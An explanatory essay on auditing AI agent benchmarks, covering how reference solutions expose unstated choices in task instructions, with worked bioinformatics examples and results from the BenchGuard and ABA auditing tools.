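# Reference solutions and agents' programs as evidence in benchmark audits

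## What makes a benchmark task well specified?

A benchmark is a set of tasks with an agreed scoring method, used to compare AI systems. Early benchmarks for language models consisted mostly of short-answer questions scored against a key. An answer key is no longer enough for AI agents, which are language models that use tools to run commands, edit files and write programs over many steps. Researchers test agents with execution-based benchmarks, in which the agent works in a computer environment and software or a model judge grades what it produces. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, count more than 200 benchmarks for agents since 2024.

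### The parts of a task

A task in such a benchmark has four artifacts. The instruction is the text the agent receives, which describes what it must produce. The environment is the system the agent works in, usually a container (a packaged copy of an operating system with its software and data files). The reference solution is the benchmark author's program or answer for the task. The evaluator is the set of tests, the scoring script or the model judge that determines whether a submission passes.

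Some authors call the reference solution a "gold patch" or an "oracle", and many call the evaluator a "verifier". The division into four parts is fairly stable, and Shi and colleagues have ported more than 80 benchmarks to a common format that uses it. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists a fifth part, the limits on time, memory and processors, but these can equally count as part of the environment.

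SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of programming tasks, shows how the parts fit together. The instruction is a problem report from the code-hosting site GitHub, and the environment holds the software project it concerns. The reference solution is the change the project's developers made to fix the problem. The evaluator runs tests from that change, and the agent never sees them. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) points out that developers wrote most of these tests to confirm that one particular fix works. They had no reason to make the tests accept every fix that works.

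An attempt at the task also produces a program, which is the code the agent wrote, and a trace, which records the agent's actions, reasoning, outputs and test results. The trace can contain much that the score leaves out. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) describes an agent that loads the right data, filters it sensibly and then picks a reasonable statistical method other than the author's. Under pass-or-fail scoring, it gets the same zero as an agent that went wrong at every step.

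The reference solution and an agent's program do not have equal standing in an audit, because the reference solution is part of the benchmark and the agent's program is not. A mistake in the reference solution can distort the score of every agent that attempts the task, while a mistake in an agent's program affects only that attempt. The reference solution also often influences the grading. In ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis, the evaluator compares the agent's output with the reference program's output, so a choice that the author made but did not mention can determine which agents pass. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a tool that uses language models to check a task's four artifacts against one another. When BenchGuard also gives the models an agent's program, it puts the program under the heading "Supporting Evidence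 Only".

### The five-developer test

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable definition of "well specified". Its tool, Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), uses a language model to inspect benchmark tasks one at a time. For each task, the model considers five hypothetical developers who know the task's field well and receive only the prompt. The task is well specified if most of them could reliably produce a solution that the tests accept. It has a defect if most would produce solutions that the tests reject.

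Under ABA's rubric, developers given "only the prompt" may also use the files that come with the task and standard knowledge of their field, but they may not see the tests. The five developers are hypothetical, so the verdict is a judgment about what competent readers would do, and two auditors can disagree about it.

Other authors use different criteria. Aggarwal and Hu ask whether *every* correct fix by competent developers who have seen neither the tests nor the original fix would pass. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), an essay that grew out of reviewing tasks for the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, proposes a rough guide that needs no reference solution. Two experts read the instruction and each writes an evaluator. The task is well specified if any submission that passes one would also pass the other.

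One of Aggarwal and Hu's examples shows how the three definitions work. The task, taken from a bug report, is to stop a date-selection widget in the web framework Django from crashing when a request supplies a very large year, month or day. The hidden test requires the widget to return exactly the string "0-0-0" for such input, which the report never mentions. A developer might instead return the submitted values, as the widget already does with other invalid dates. That would stop the crash but fail the test. Under Aggarwal and Hu's definition, this one fix is enough to make the task poorly specified. The task also does badly by Bercovich's guide, since one expert might check only that the crash is gone while another also checks the returned value. Under ABA's definition, the result depends on how many of the five would happen to return "0-0-0". Probably few would, but that is a guess.

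The definitions lead to different results in milder cases. Aggarwal and Hu's two model judges flagged four tasks that all three human annotators had cleared and that at least 90% of the 30 best submissions had solved. The tests in these tasks do require details that the text leaves open, such as the order of a de-duplicated list or the shape of an array, but agents nearly always choose what the tests require. Aggarwal and Hu count the four as false alarms. Under a literal reading of their own question, though, such tasks are poorly specified, while under ABA's they are well specified if developers choose as agents do. The strict question is easier to settle, because a single reasonable fix that fails is enough. The majority question gives a better idea of how much the gap distorts scores, but answering it requires an estimate that nobody can check without running the experiment.

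### Ambiguity and difficulty

A task can be well specified even if all five developers fail it. Wang and colleagues count a task as sound if the developers understand what the prompt asks but lack the skill, time or insight to do it. They also accept a vague prompt when the expected approach is standard in the field. A failure points to a defect only if a competent reader could not reliably work out from the prompt what passing means. It doesn't count as a defect in the task if an agent misreads a clear requirement, introduces a bug or runs out of time on a slow strategy.

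Pass rates alone cannot separate hard tasks from broken ones, so anyone who selects tasks because agents fail them will collect both. To collect hard tasks, Shi and colleagues started with a pool of 6,627 and kept the 1,311 on which three leading models succeeded in at most a third of their trials. An automated auditor then removed some of these, but human reviewers still rejected roughly a third of the hardest remaining candidates as broken. In one rejected task, from SWE-bench Pro, the tests checked for particular identifier strings and log-message formats that the instruction never specified.

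Aggarwal and Hu applied their judges to SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that human annotators had screened for this problem. The 30 best submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. Harder tasks were flagged more often, but the gap stayed above 50 percentage points at every level of difficulty, so difficulty explains at most part of it. The gap doesn't prove that the failed patches were correct, since the judges might have picked up some other property of troublesome tasks. Aggarwal and Hu acknowledge this, and they tested it separately by loosening the tests.

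According to Bercovich, many task authors begin with a prompt that agents can solve and then delete words until the agents fail. The resulting task looks hard but becomes trivial once someone restores the missing words. Bercovich writes that difficulty "should be intrinsic, not a missing fact". When an author and a reviewer disagree over a piece of information, Bercovich suggests adding it to the instruction and running the task again. If the task goes from very hard to very easy, it was testing whether the agent knew that one piece of information.

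### A constructed example

The following task is an invented example with numbers small enough to check by hand. The instruction is to compute the Pearson correlation between gene length and mean expression, which measures how active a gene is in a sample. The Pearson correlation, *r*, measures how closely points follow a straight line, from −1 for a perfect falling line to 1 for a perfect rising line. The data file contains six genes.

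| Gene | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Mean expression | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

One program uses all six genes. Their mean length is 3.5 and their mean expression is 3.33. The products of the deviations from these means sum to −10, and the squared deviations sum to 17.5 for length and 53.3 for expression, so the correlation is *r* = −10 / √(17.5 × 53.3), or about −0.33. Another program first drops genes E and F because they show no expression. In the remaining four genes, expression is always twice the length, so *r* is 1.00.

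Both programs correctly compute the correlation that the instruction asks for, but over different sets of genes. Suppose the benchmark's author wrote the program with the filter and built the evaluator from its output, so that only answers close to 1.00 pass. The program that used all six genes then fails, although the instruction doesn't rule out what it did. The filter is a hidden assumption, meaning a choice that the author made in the reference solution or the evaluator, that affects the graded result, and that nobody can learn from what the agent receives.

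The task passes ABA's test if nearly all of five bioinformaticians would routinely drop E and F, but not if they would split. Near-universal agreement would make the filter a convention of the field. Adding "use only genes with non-zero expression" to the instruction removes the doubt without making the calculation easier.

Benchmark authors often run the reference solution through the evaluator before they release a task, and *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark with the same four-part tasks, requires a perfect pass for acceptance. This check would miss the flaw here because the evaluator's expected value came from the reference solution, so that solution would pass every time.

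The flaw occurs in a real task from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark that gives agents biological datasets to analyse. FutureHouse describes it as 53 analytical scenarios with 296 research questions. The task, Case 3 in Tu and colleagues' paper, is about the correlation between gene length and mean expression in protein-coding genes. The reference program first filters the genes by their summed expression, but the instruction doesn't mention a filter. Domain experts who had separately revised part of the benchmark recorded what is very likely the same problem. In their entry for question bix-22-q4, they note that the wording left open whether to use all genes or only expressed protein-coding ones. Tu and colleagues do not link the two, but the descriptions match closely.

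### Where a defect can lie

Good specification is one requirement among several. Before Buchanan and colleagues' auditors may record "no defect found", the evaluator must also accept the reference solution and check the intended behaviour, and the time and memory limits must be sufficient. BenchGuard sorts defects by the artifact at fault:

- Instruction: the text omits something that a solver needs, or contradicts itself or another artifact.
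- Reference solution: the author's program or answer is wrong whichever way one reads the instruction, for instance because it uses the wrong formula.
- Evaluator: the tests reject valid work or accept invalid work, as when a check for an exact string fails a correct program over a missing line break at the end.
- Environment: the system lacks something that the task needs, as when the instruction directs the agent to the project's version history and the container has no version-control software.

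Other auditors classify defects differently. Wang and colleagues count a wrong reference answer as an evaluation defect, so they have three categories. Buchanan and colleagues choose labels that indicate the likely repair. One label, task drift, covers tasks that broke after release because a software package or a web page changed. They found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, some with more than one kind. Drift affected 43% of the defective tasks and environment problems 29%. The most common defect, in 57%, was a mismatch between instruction and evaluator. In the task query-optimize, for example, the evaluator required the agent to leave a database file unchanged, byte for byte, but the instruction didn't say so.

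A mismatch of that kind can be fixed in either the instruction or the evaluator. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench repaired query-optimize by writing the rule into the instruction, but they could have removed the check from the evaluator instead. Likewise, the gene task could be repaired by stating the filter or by recomputing the expected answer without it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two conditions for a sound benchmark, which helps explain why auditors can agree that a task is broken but classify the fault differently. Task validity means that an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the evaluator reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. If success means doing what the instruction states, the program that used all six genes succeeded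 and the evaluator misreported it, so outcome validity failed. If success means doing what the author intended, a fully capable analyst could fail because the instruction lacks one sentence, so task validity failed. By default, BenchGuard attributes such mismatches to the instruction unless the reference program is itself wrong.

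## What does the reference solution reveal about the instruction?

When an instruction leaves a choice open, a working program still has to implement one option. The wording of the gene-length task allows silent genes to be dropped or kept, and the program does one or the other. An auditor can therefore use the reference solution to identify the choices behind the expected answer and compare them with the text the agent receives.

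The way authors build benchmark tasks makes gaps in the instructions likely. In *ScienceAgentBench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) drew 102 tasks from 44 published studies in four fields. For each task, their annotators adapted the study's code into a reference program, then wrote the evaluator, and wrote the instruction last. The team kept the instructions short because they wanted agents that don't depend on detailed directions from a scientist. Each instruction therefore summarizes an existing program and omits some of its details.

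### Tracing the program line by line

The auditor first reads the instruction alone and writes down what it requires. The auditor then reads the reference program line by line and lists each choice that could have been made differently, such as which files and columns to read, which rows to drop, which statistical method and settings to use, and how to format the saved result. A choice is a hidden assumption if a reasonable alternative would change the graded result and the agent cannot tell from what it receives which option the author chose.

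The answer to the BIXBench question bix-52-q2 can depend heavily on two such choices. The question concerns the average density of CpG sites, places in DNA where the letter C comes just before a G. The numbers below are invented. A megabase is a million letters of DNA.

| Chromosome | Length (megabases) | CpG sites | Sites per megabase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,000 | 50 |
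| 3 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

"Average density" can mean the total number of sites divided by the total length, which gives 2,000 / 200 = 10 sites per megabase. It can also mean the average of the three chromosomes' densities, which gives (10 + 50 + 0) / 3 = 20. If the program first drops chromosome 3 because it has no sites, the results become 2,000 / 120 = 16.7 and (10 + 50) / 2 = 30.

The phrase permits all four answers, but a reference program produces only one. Someone who reads only the question may never think of the alternatives, but a line of code that drops empty chromosomes is hard to overlook. Experts who revised the question addressed both the ambiguous phrase and the missing filter, which have separate entries in the list that Tu and colleagues compiled from the revisions.

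The evaluator determines whether an alternative changes the graded result. One ScienceAgentBench task asks for a model that predicts whether drugs are toxic. Its evaluator accepts any model with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.77, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1. Many methods can pass, so leaving the method out of the instruction may do no harm. Another task asks when a person fell asleep and woke up, and its evaluator accepts only times very close to the reference values. If the reference program uses a cut-off that shifts these times and the instruction doesn't state it, that cut-off could determine which agents pass.

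The auditor must also check what agents can learn from sources other than the instruction. ScienceAgentBench agents receive a preview of the dataset and, in some runs, notes from subject experts. The notes for the toxicity task recommend a particular way to represent molecules, which the instruction leaves out, so only agents that receive the notes can learn this choice. Agents can also find the column names in the data files, but the files will rarely show which threshold the author preferred.

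### Choices missing from real instructions

In Task 29 of ScienceAgentBench, the instruction tells the agent to use "ecg_1000hz.csv", but the reference program reads "bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv". Judging by the names, the first file holds a heart recording with 1,000 measurements per second and the second holds data with 100. BenchGuard proposes changing the instruction to name the file that actually comes with the task. The comparison alone shows only that the instruction and the program disagree, and in other tasks the reference solution is at fault.

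Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions. One BIXBench task is to compare gene activity between patients with a disease linked to the gene ASXL1 and a control group. The reference program uses the formula "~sex + condition", which estimates the disease's effect after allowing for differences between the sexes. The instruction never mentions sex. An analyst who compares the two groups directly follows the instruction but may get a different list of significant genes. The experts' revisions address a missing sex covariate in question bix-49-q4, which is probably the same case.

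The task bix-27-q5 uses principal component analysis, which condenses many variables into a smaller set of components. The reference program keeps 100 components, but the question didn't state how many to keep. Keeping a different number can change anything the program computes from them. The experts revised both the question and its expected answer.

Question bix-53-q5 asks about "all significantly differentially expressed genes", but its reference program removes two samples, KL3 and WL3, which the instruction doesn't mention. All five models that Tu and colleagues used as auditors flagged the removal as a serious problem, but the experts who reviewed the question did not. Tu and colleagues suspect that the program's author had a methodological reason for dropping the samples. They call the case a strong possible inconsistency because nobody has confirmed it as a defect. They suggest either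 stating the removal or keeping all the samples.

### BenchGuard's static audit

BenchGuard has a language model make the comparison. Its static audit uses only the benchmark's artifacts, so no agent has to attempt the task. For each task, the model receives a single prompt containing the instruction, the reference program and evaluator with numbered lines, and descriptions of the data and environment. BenchGuard also runs ordinary software checks. Without a reference program, it can still examine the other artifacts, but it can't compare the author's choices with the instruction.

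The prompt takes the model through six phases:

1. Task understanding: the model works out what output and computation the instruction asks for. It also notes whether the agent will work in a container, which affects what the agent can find out for itself.
2. Reference solution: the model traces the program line by line and compares its files, columns, algorithm, measure and output format with the instruction.
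3. Evaluator: the model checks whether the script tests what the instruction asks for, accepts every valid output format and uses suitable tolerances.
4. Instruction: for each possible omission, the model decides whether the agent could discover the detail while working. File names and column names usually count as discoverable. Methods, thresholds and covariates do not, and only these go forward as concerns.
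5. Environment: the model looks for wrong file paths, missing software and unrealistic resource limits.
6. Consolidation: the model merges duplicates, separates concerns that it has lumped together, and writes the findings.

The model should consolidate its findings because a single omission can turn up in several phases. In the gene-length task, it might notice that the program drops data, that the evaluator checks for the filtered value, and that the instruction doesn't mention the filter. Under BenchGuard's one-fix test, concerns count as one finding if a single repair would resolve them all. Adding a sentence about the filter to the instruction would resolve all three, so the model should report them as one finding.

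The split test guards against the opposite mistake by checking whether someone could fix concern A while concern B remained. In the CpG question, defining "average density" would still leave open whether to drop empty chromosomes, so the question has two defects. Tu and colleagues used the same test to count the problems that the BIXBench experts had fixed. The 17 revised tasks contained 24 separate issues: twelve tasks had one issue, three had two, and two had three.

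Each finding must cite the file, line numbers and code that support it, recommend a repair, and include a severity level and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The model leaves out findings that score below 0.3. If the model can't show concrete harm to the scoring, it should call the finding a warning instead of a bug. The confidence score is the model's own estimate, and Tu and colleagues caution that it is not a calibrated probability. An expert still has to read the evidence, because a score of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten such findings are correct.

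### Static results on two benchmarks

Tu and colleagues ran the static audit with five models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. To score the audits, another model compared each finding with each known defect. A match is exact if both describe the same root cause and partial if the finding only points to the right area. Exact recall is the share of known defects with an exact match. The table gives the number of defects matched, and its last row counts the defects that at least one model found.

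| Auditor | ScienceAgentBench, exact (of 12) | Exact or partial | BIXBench Verified-50, exact (of 24) | Exact or partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 7 | 9 | 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 11 | 8 | 14 |
| Any of the five | 11 | 12 | 20 | 23 |

The audit covered all 102 ScienceAgentBench tasks and was scored against 12 defects that the benchmark's authors confirmed. BenchGuard classifies seven of them as defects in the instruction, four in the reference solution and one in the evaluator. Exact recall was 58.3% for four of the models and 83.3% for Opus 4.6, which reached 91.7% when it could also read agents' programs.

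These percentages do not show what share of the benchmark's defects BenchGuard can find, because BenchGuard's own auditing discovered all 12. Any defect that the auditing missed is not counted, so it cannot lower the score. If the benchmark contained 40 defects and the auditing had found only these 12, Opus 4.6 would still score 83.3%, despite finding only 10 of the 40. The authors' confirmation establishes that the 12 defects are real, and the results show how reliably a single run recovers them.

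BIXBench Verified-50 gives a better estimate, since its list of defects came from experts who revised the tasks independently of BenchGuard. (Phylo, which employs several of BenchGuard's authors, released the revised subset.) The best single model, Opus 4.6, exactly matched 13 of the 24 issues, or 54.2%. The five models together matched 20, or 83.3%. Only 11 were found by at least three models, so much of the gain came from issues that only one or two models found.

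The gain requires more reading time. The five models produced 383 findings on the 50 tasks, counting duplicates, and most matched no expert revision. Gemini 3.0 Flash reported the most findings, 114, which may partly explain why it came at least close on 23 issues but found the root cause of only 11. Running all five models cost less than $15 in total and took under 12 minutes.

Twenty-one of the 24 issues lie in the instruction, so the set is a good test of this comparison. By a rough count, a third of those 21 concern the meaning of a phrase rather than a missing step or setting. The only issue that every model missed was of this kind. It involved a "frequency ratio" in bix-54-q7, which the experts clarified as the proportion of one bacterial strain. A dropped sample stands out in code as an extra operation, whereas an ambiguous phrase adds no operation because the program just computes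 one of the quantities the phrase could mean. That might explain why every model missed the issue, though a single case is weak evidence.

The figure of 20 also depends on which model judges the matches. Tu and colleagues used Gemini 3.0 Flash, then repeated the comparison with GPT-5.4, which counted 19 exact matches, and Sonnet 4.6, which counted 17. They checked every one of Gemini's exact matches by hand and found none wrong, so the disagreement seems to be about where an exact match ends and a partial one begins.

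BenchGuard also exists as a set of instructions for coding agents, which explore a benchmark's files themselves. With OpenAI's Codex, this version matched 20 of the 24 BIXBench issues, as many as the five models together, but only 7 of the 12 ScienceAgentBench defects. With Anthropic's Claude Code, it matched 14 of the BIXBench issues and 10 of the ScienceAgentBench defects. Each agent did better on one benchmark, which is a reason not to rank auditors on sets this small. Codex also audited 200 tasks from ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild software from scratch, and reported 114 likely defects in 45 of them. The maintainers have confirmed some, but most of these findings concern the environment and provide little evidence about unstated choices in instructions.

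### Why authors and reviewers miss the gaps

Nine subject experts examined ScienceAgentBench's tasks before release, and Chen and colleagues revised 41 instructions in response. The annotators then ran the programs for one another's tasks and refined 29 tasks. Even so, seven of the defects that the authors later confirmed were still in the instructions. Tu and colleagues draw on the psychological ideas of design fixation and the curse of knowledge to suggest that authors become attached to their own solution and assume that its choices are obvious to others.

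David Jansson and Steven Smith introduced the concept of design fixation in 1991. They asked engineering students to design a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people or a cheap spill-proof coffee cup, and showed half of them an example design first. Smith later recounted in *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas* that both halves produced equally many ideas, but those who had seen the example were far more likely to repeat its features, including its flaws. The example measuring cup lacked a device to handle overflow, and students who saw it tended to leave the device out. In the coffee-cup task, the experimenters pointed out the problem with straws and mouthpieces and forbade them, but students kept including them. Professional engineers showed the effect as well.

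*Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?* (Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso, 2017) quotes the original, narrow definition of fixation as "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits conceptual design. It proposes a broader definition, under which any unconscious bias from earlier experience, knowledge or assumptions can restrict what a designer explores. This is closer to the situation of a benchmark author who has one working program in mind, but the evidence behind it is still limited. *Creativity and fixation in the real world* (Crilly, 2019) found that laboratory experiments with students dominate the research and that detailed accounts of real projects are scarce. Later experiments also gave mixed results, as mechanical engineers copied examples but industrial designers did not.

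The curse of knowledge resembles the author's problem more closely, because it concerns judgments about what other people know. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, asked 51 students to predict the 1980 earnings of eight companies from financial reports. Other students read the same reports with the actual earnings filled in, and estimated the first group's average prediction. They should have ignored the actual earnings, but their estimates moved towards those figures.

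The size of the bias is the *w* in a simple formula:

estimate = *w* × actual earnings + (1 − *w*) × the first group's average prediction

If the first group predicted $3 per share on average and the company earned $4, an unbiased estimate of that average is $3, which gives a *w* of 0. An estimate of $3.50 gives a *w* of 0.5, and an estimate of $4, which assumes that the first group knew the result, gives a *w* of 1. Students who had not seen the actual earnings showed no such bias when they estimated the same average.

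Small payments for accuracy did not remove the bias, and telling people the correct answer after each estimate did not reduce it. The bias fell by about half when the students traded assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions, apparently in part because less biased students traded more often. Camerer and colleagues conclude that the curse of knowledge makes expertise harder to pass on and makes the need to pass it on seem smaller. A benchmark author with this bias would leave the sex covariate out of the instruction, assuming that any competent analyst would include it.

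Applying either idea to benchmark authors is an interpretation, because the students in these experiments designed cups and estimated forecasts and didn't write task instructions. Tu and colleagues present fixation as a way to understand the errors but did not test it. There are also other causes. Chen and colleagues left details out deliberately, and the wrong file name in task 29 looks like an ordinary slip. A direct test would give some experts only the instruction and others the instruction with the reference program, then count the omissions each group reported. If the curse of knowledge is responsible, the experts who had seen the program should report fewer.

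Knowledge of the solution cannot be the whole explanation, because BenchGuard's models read the reference program too. The models and the reviewers also had different tasks. Chen and colleagues asked their expert reviewers whether each instruction gave an accurate high-level description of its program. "Compare gene activity in patients and controls" meets that standard even if the program also adjusts for sex, so a careful reviewer could approve it. BenchGuard's models are told to look for individual choices that an agent could not discover, and the same sentence fails that check because it omits the adjustment for sex.

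## When is an unstated choice a defect?

A hundred-line reference program may contain dozens of choices, such as which software library to use, how to order the steps and how to store intermediate results. Most of these don't belong in an instruction, because an instruction that listed them all would be the program rewritten in English. An auditor therefore needs a rule for deciding which omissions to report.

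### Two ways to sort omissions

BenchGuard's rule, which Tu and colleagues call the discoverability gate, drops details that an agent could discover while working and keeps the rest. It is the fourth phase of BenchGuard's static audit. The gate sorts details by type, such as column names or methods, so the auditing model can apply it without estimating what developers would do.

ABA's ratings depend on how hard it would be for a competent reader to close the gap. Wang and colleagues define three levels of severity:

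- 0 (none): The instruction is sufficient. It may be vague if the expected approach is standard in the field.
- 1 (minor): A competent developer can reach the expected solution, but only with deliberate work, such as reading documentation or weighing a few standard approaches. Some developers will settle on a reasonable reading that the tests reject.
- 2 (major): No amount of expertise makes up for what the instruction leaves out, or the tests look for something other than what it describes.

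The table applies both rules to five choices. Wang and colleagues rated the socket path, and the other ratings are one interpretation of their definitions.

| Unstated choice | Discoverability gate | ABA severity |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the column that holds gene length | Drop | 0 |
| Correcting p-values when testing thousands of genes | Keep | 0 |
| Which of two standard methods "KEGG enrichment" means (bix-32-q2) | Keep | 1 |
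| Keeping 100 principal components (bix-27-q5) | Keep | 2 |
| Path of a socket file that the test connects to | Keep | 2 |

The rules give different results for the p-values. A study that tests thousands of genes will produce many false positives by chance, so bioinformaticians routinely correct for this. The correction is a method, so the gate, applied literally, keeps it. But nearly every competent analyst would make the correction, so it scores 0 on ABA's scale. An auditor who relies on the gate alone will report many such conventions.

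KEGG is a database of biological pathways. An enrichment analysis can test whether a pathway contains more of the selected genes than chance would predict, or it can rank all the genes and test whether the pathway's genes cluster near one end of the ranking. Analysts use both methods, so a competent reader could narrow the choice to these two and still pick the wrong one, whereas no similar reasoning would lead a reader to exactly 100 components.

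The socket path comes from install-windows-3.11, a Terminal-Bench task in which the agent runs an old version of Windows in the emulator QEMU and lets other programs send it keystrokes. The test connects through a file at /tmp/qemu-monitor.sock, but many other QEMU setups are also valid. File names normally count as discoverable, but the agent can't discover this one because it has to create the file itself.

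Inputs that already exist can be hard to identify too. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deleted details from tasks that agents could already solve. In MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every task at least once in three attempts when the instructions were complete. It solved 37% of the versions that lacked a constraint, such as a threshold or a method, and 41% of those that lacked an input, such as a file or data source. *LHAW* favoured deleting details that looked hard to guess, so these figures don't show how much a typical missing file name matters. But they are a reason to check that the agent can identify the right file before dropping the concern.

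The gate also covers only omissions. BenchGuard's records list the wrong file name in ScienceAgentBench's task 29 as a critical defect, although file names are discoverable. An agent that looks in the folder will find the file that exists, but it cannot tell whether the instruction or the folder is mistaken.

### Hindsight

ABA's scale requires the auditor to estimate what developers would do without seeing the reference solution, but the auditor has usually read it. Once someone knows that the program drops silent genes, dropping them seems natural. Students in Camerer and colleagues' experiment had the same difficulty ignoring earnings figures they had already seen.

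The formula from that experiment shows how the bias could change a verdict. Suppose two of five bioinformaticians would drop the silent genes. Knowing the solution may pull an auditor's estimate towards all five. If *w* is 0.5, the auditor estimates that 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5 of them would drop the genes. That is a majority, so the auditor passes a task that most of the five would fail.

Under ABA's rubric, if the instruction allows several reasonable readings and the tests accept only one, the gap is a finding "even if the reference solution makes the intended interpretation obvious". The auditor then rates its severity by what a developer could work out from the instruction alone.

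The rule protects the decision to report a gap from hindsight better than it protects the rating. For example, some instructions refer to a website as it stood on a past date without supplying a saved copy. Under the rubric, this gap is minor if the reference solution shows a standard way to recover the old version, and major if no standard way exists. But a method may seem standard to an auditor who has already seen it in the solution. Auditors can guard against this by writing down the plausible readings of the instruction before opening the solution, or by asking someone who hasn't seen the solution to rate the gap.

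### The cost of reporting too much

Comparing a program with its instruction line by line can also produce the opposite error, because an auditor can object to any line. When five models audited BIXBench Verified-50, 272 of their findings matched none of the experts' revisions. Tu and colleagues sorted all 272, which include duplicates because several models often reported the same thing.

| Type of unmatched finding | Number |
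|---|---|
| Complaint about scoring, with no demonstrated harm | 112 |
| Objection to a defensible scientific choice | 48 |
| Request to state something the environment already supplies | 44 |
| Valid clarification that doesn't affect the score | 44 |
| Strong inconsistency between the benchmark's artifacts | 24 |

The 24 strong inconsistencies come from five tasks, and Tu and colleagues call them possible defects because nobody has confirmed them. Only one of the five tasks involves an unstated choice, the unexplained removal of samples KL3 and WL3. The others contain contradictions or plain mistakes. Question bix-52-q6, for instance, is about a jackdaw, but the expected answer seems to describe a zebra finch. In bix-37-q4, the evaluator strips the minus sign from the answer.

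Four of the models reported five strong inconsistencies each and the other reported four, so they probably found mostly the same ones. Agreement between models therefore looks like a good filter for contradictions. It works less well for omissions, since three or more models agreed on only 11 of the 24 issues that the experts had fixed.

Some of the 48 objections to scientific choices may deserve a second look. The benchmark isn't defective just because a model's output favors another method, unless other competent analysts would choose that method and the evaluator would reject their answers. Objections that reveal a defect and those that don't both involve a defensible choice by the author, so a quick sort can easily group them together.

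Reading the findings took less than an hour, so the time matters less than the risk that an author will act on all of them and fill the instructions with unnecessary rules, or that someone will discard sound tasks. Excluding tasks with minor findings can change scores considerably. In Wang and colleagues' trace-informed audit of SWE-bench Verified, the top submission's score rose from 79.2% to 84.1% when they removed only tasks with major findings, and to 90.8% when they also removed tasks with minor ones. Part of the rise may come from removing hard tasks, so the figures don't measure how many failures the gaps caused.

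Reviewers checked by hand a sample of 30 minor and 56 major static findings from ABA. They agreed fully with 63% of the minor findings and at least partly with 83%. For the major findings, the figures were 73% and 91%. The samples are small, so the difference between minor and major findings could be chance.

A detailed explanation doesn't guarantee that a finding is right. In a task from the tool-use benchmark Toolathlon, the agent fills in a spreadsheet on 20 models that work with images and text. For each model, it must cite an official website or announcement if one exists, otherwise an official code repository, and otherwise a paper. ABA reported that, for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, the evaluator accepts only a link to a private individual's copy of the code, so an agent that follows the rule must fail. It rated the defect as major and cited the relevant lines, but the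 human reviewer disagreed. Wang and colleagues don't explain the reviewer's verdict, so it is unclear whether ABA's argument failed, or where.

Human experts also over-correct. One BIXBench question asks for the difference between the median "treeness" of fungi and animals, where treeness is the share of an evolutionary tree's total length that lies in its internal branches. The experts who revised the question specified that the answer should be a decimal, not a percentage. Tu and colleagues consider this addition arguably unnecessary because the evaluator, a model judge, already accepted both.

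The extra sentence does little harm here, although a judge that took it literally might reject correct percentages. It also makes auditors harder to measure, because the experts' revisions define the list of known defects, so an auditor that sensibly ignores the number format has lower recall.

### The case for leaving gaps in

Some gaps in an instruction may be worth keeping. Suppose an instruction asks for a program that unpacks uploaded archives into a folder. An archive can contain file names that point outside the folder, and a careless program would let a stranger overwrite other files on the machine. A hidden test for this seems unfair because the instruction doesn't mention the danger. But if the author added a warning, the task would show only that the agent can take a precaution that somebody else thought of.

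If authors specify how to handle every edge case, their benchmarks will mostly measure how well agents follow detailed instructions. A developer's job includes noticing what the client forgot to mention. On this argument, authors should leave out some details that a good developer would supply, and grade agents on whether they supply them. The difference between following detailed instructions and noticing what they omit might also help explain why agents' scores can rise faster than their usefulness.

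Wu makes a similar argument about science in *Hard Benchmarks Should Not Become Coding Tricks*. Wu was reviewing a task whose instruction required a simulation of photosynthesis in a leaf but did not name the equations or constants. When Wu's agent tried defensible alternatives in the reference solution, some results failed the evaluator badly, and the agent concluded that solvers would have to guess the author's choices. Wu still refused to put the constants in the instruction, because agents are already excellent at turning equations into code and finding the right equations is part of the scientific work.

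The agent's tests had nevertheless exposed a real problem, since a plant physiologist could do sound work and still fail. Wu proposed revising the instruction to name the family of models the author had in mind, which combines a standard account of photosynthesis with a standard account of how leaves open their pores. Wu would also explain whether the light values could be used in the model as given, but would still leave out the constants, which an agent with internet access could look up.

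Wu describes this as the difference between hiding the answer and hiding the question. Before the repair, the agent had to guess which of several legitimate models the task's author preferred. The repair left one target, which still took research to reach. Wu reports no new runs, so we don't know whether the repaired task is hard for agents.

### Judgement or guesswork?

The argument for leaving gaps conflicts less with auditing practice than it seems. ABA's rubric allows tests to require anything covered by standard domain knowledge. If most of five developers would protect the archive program, a hidden test for that protection is fair as it stands.

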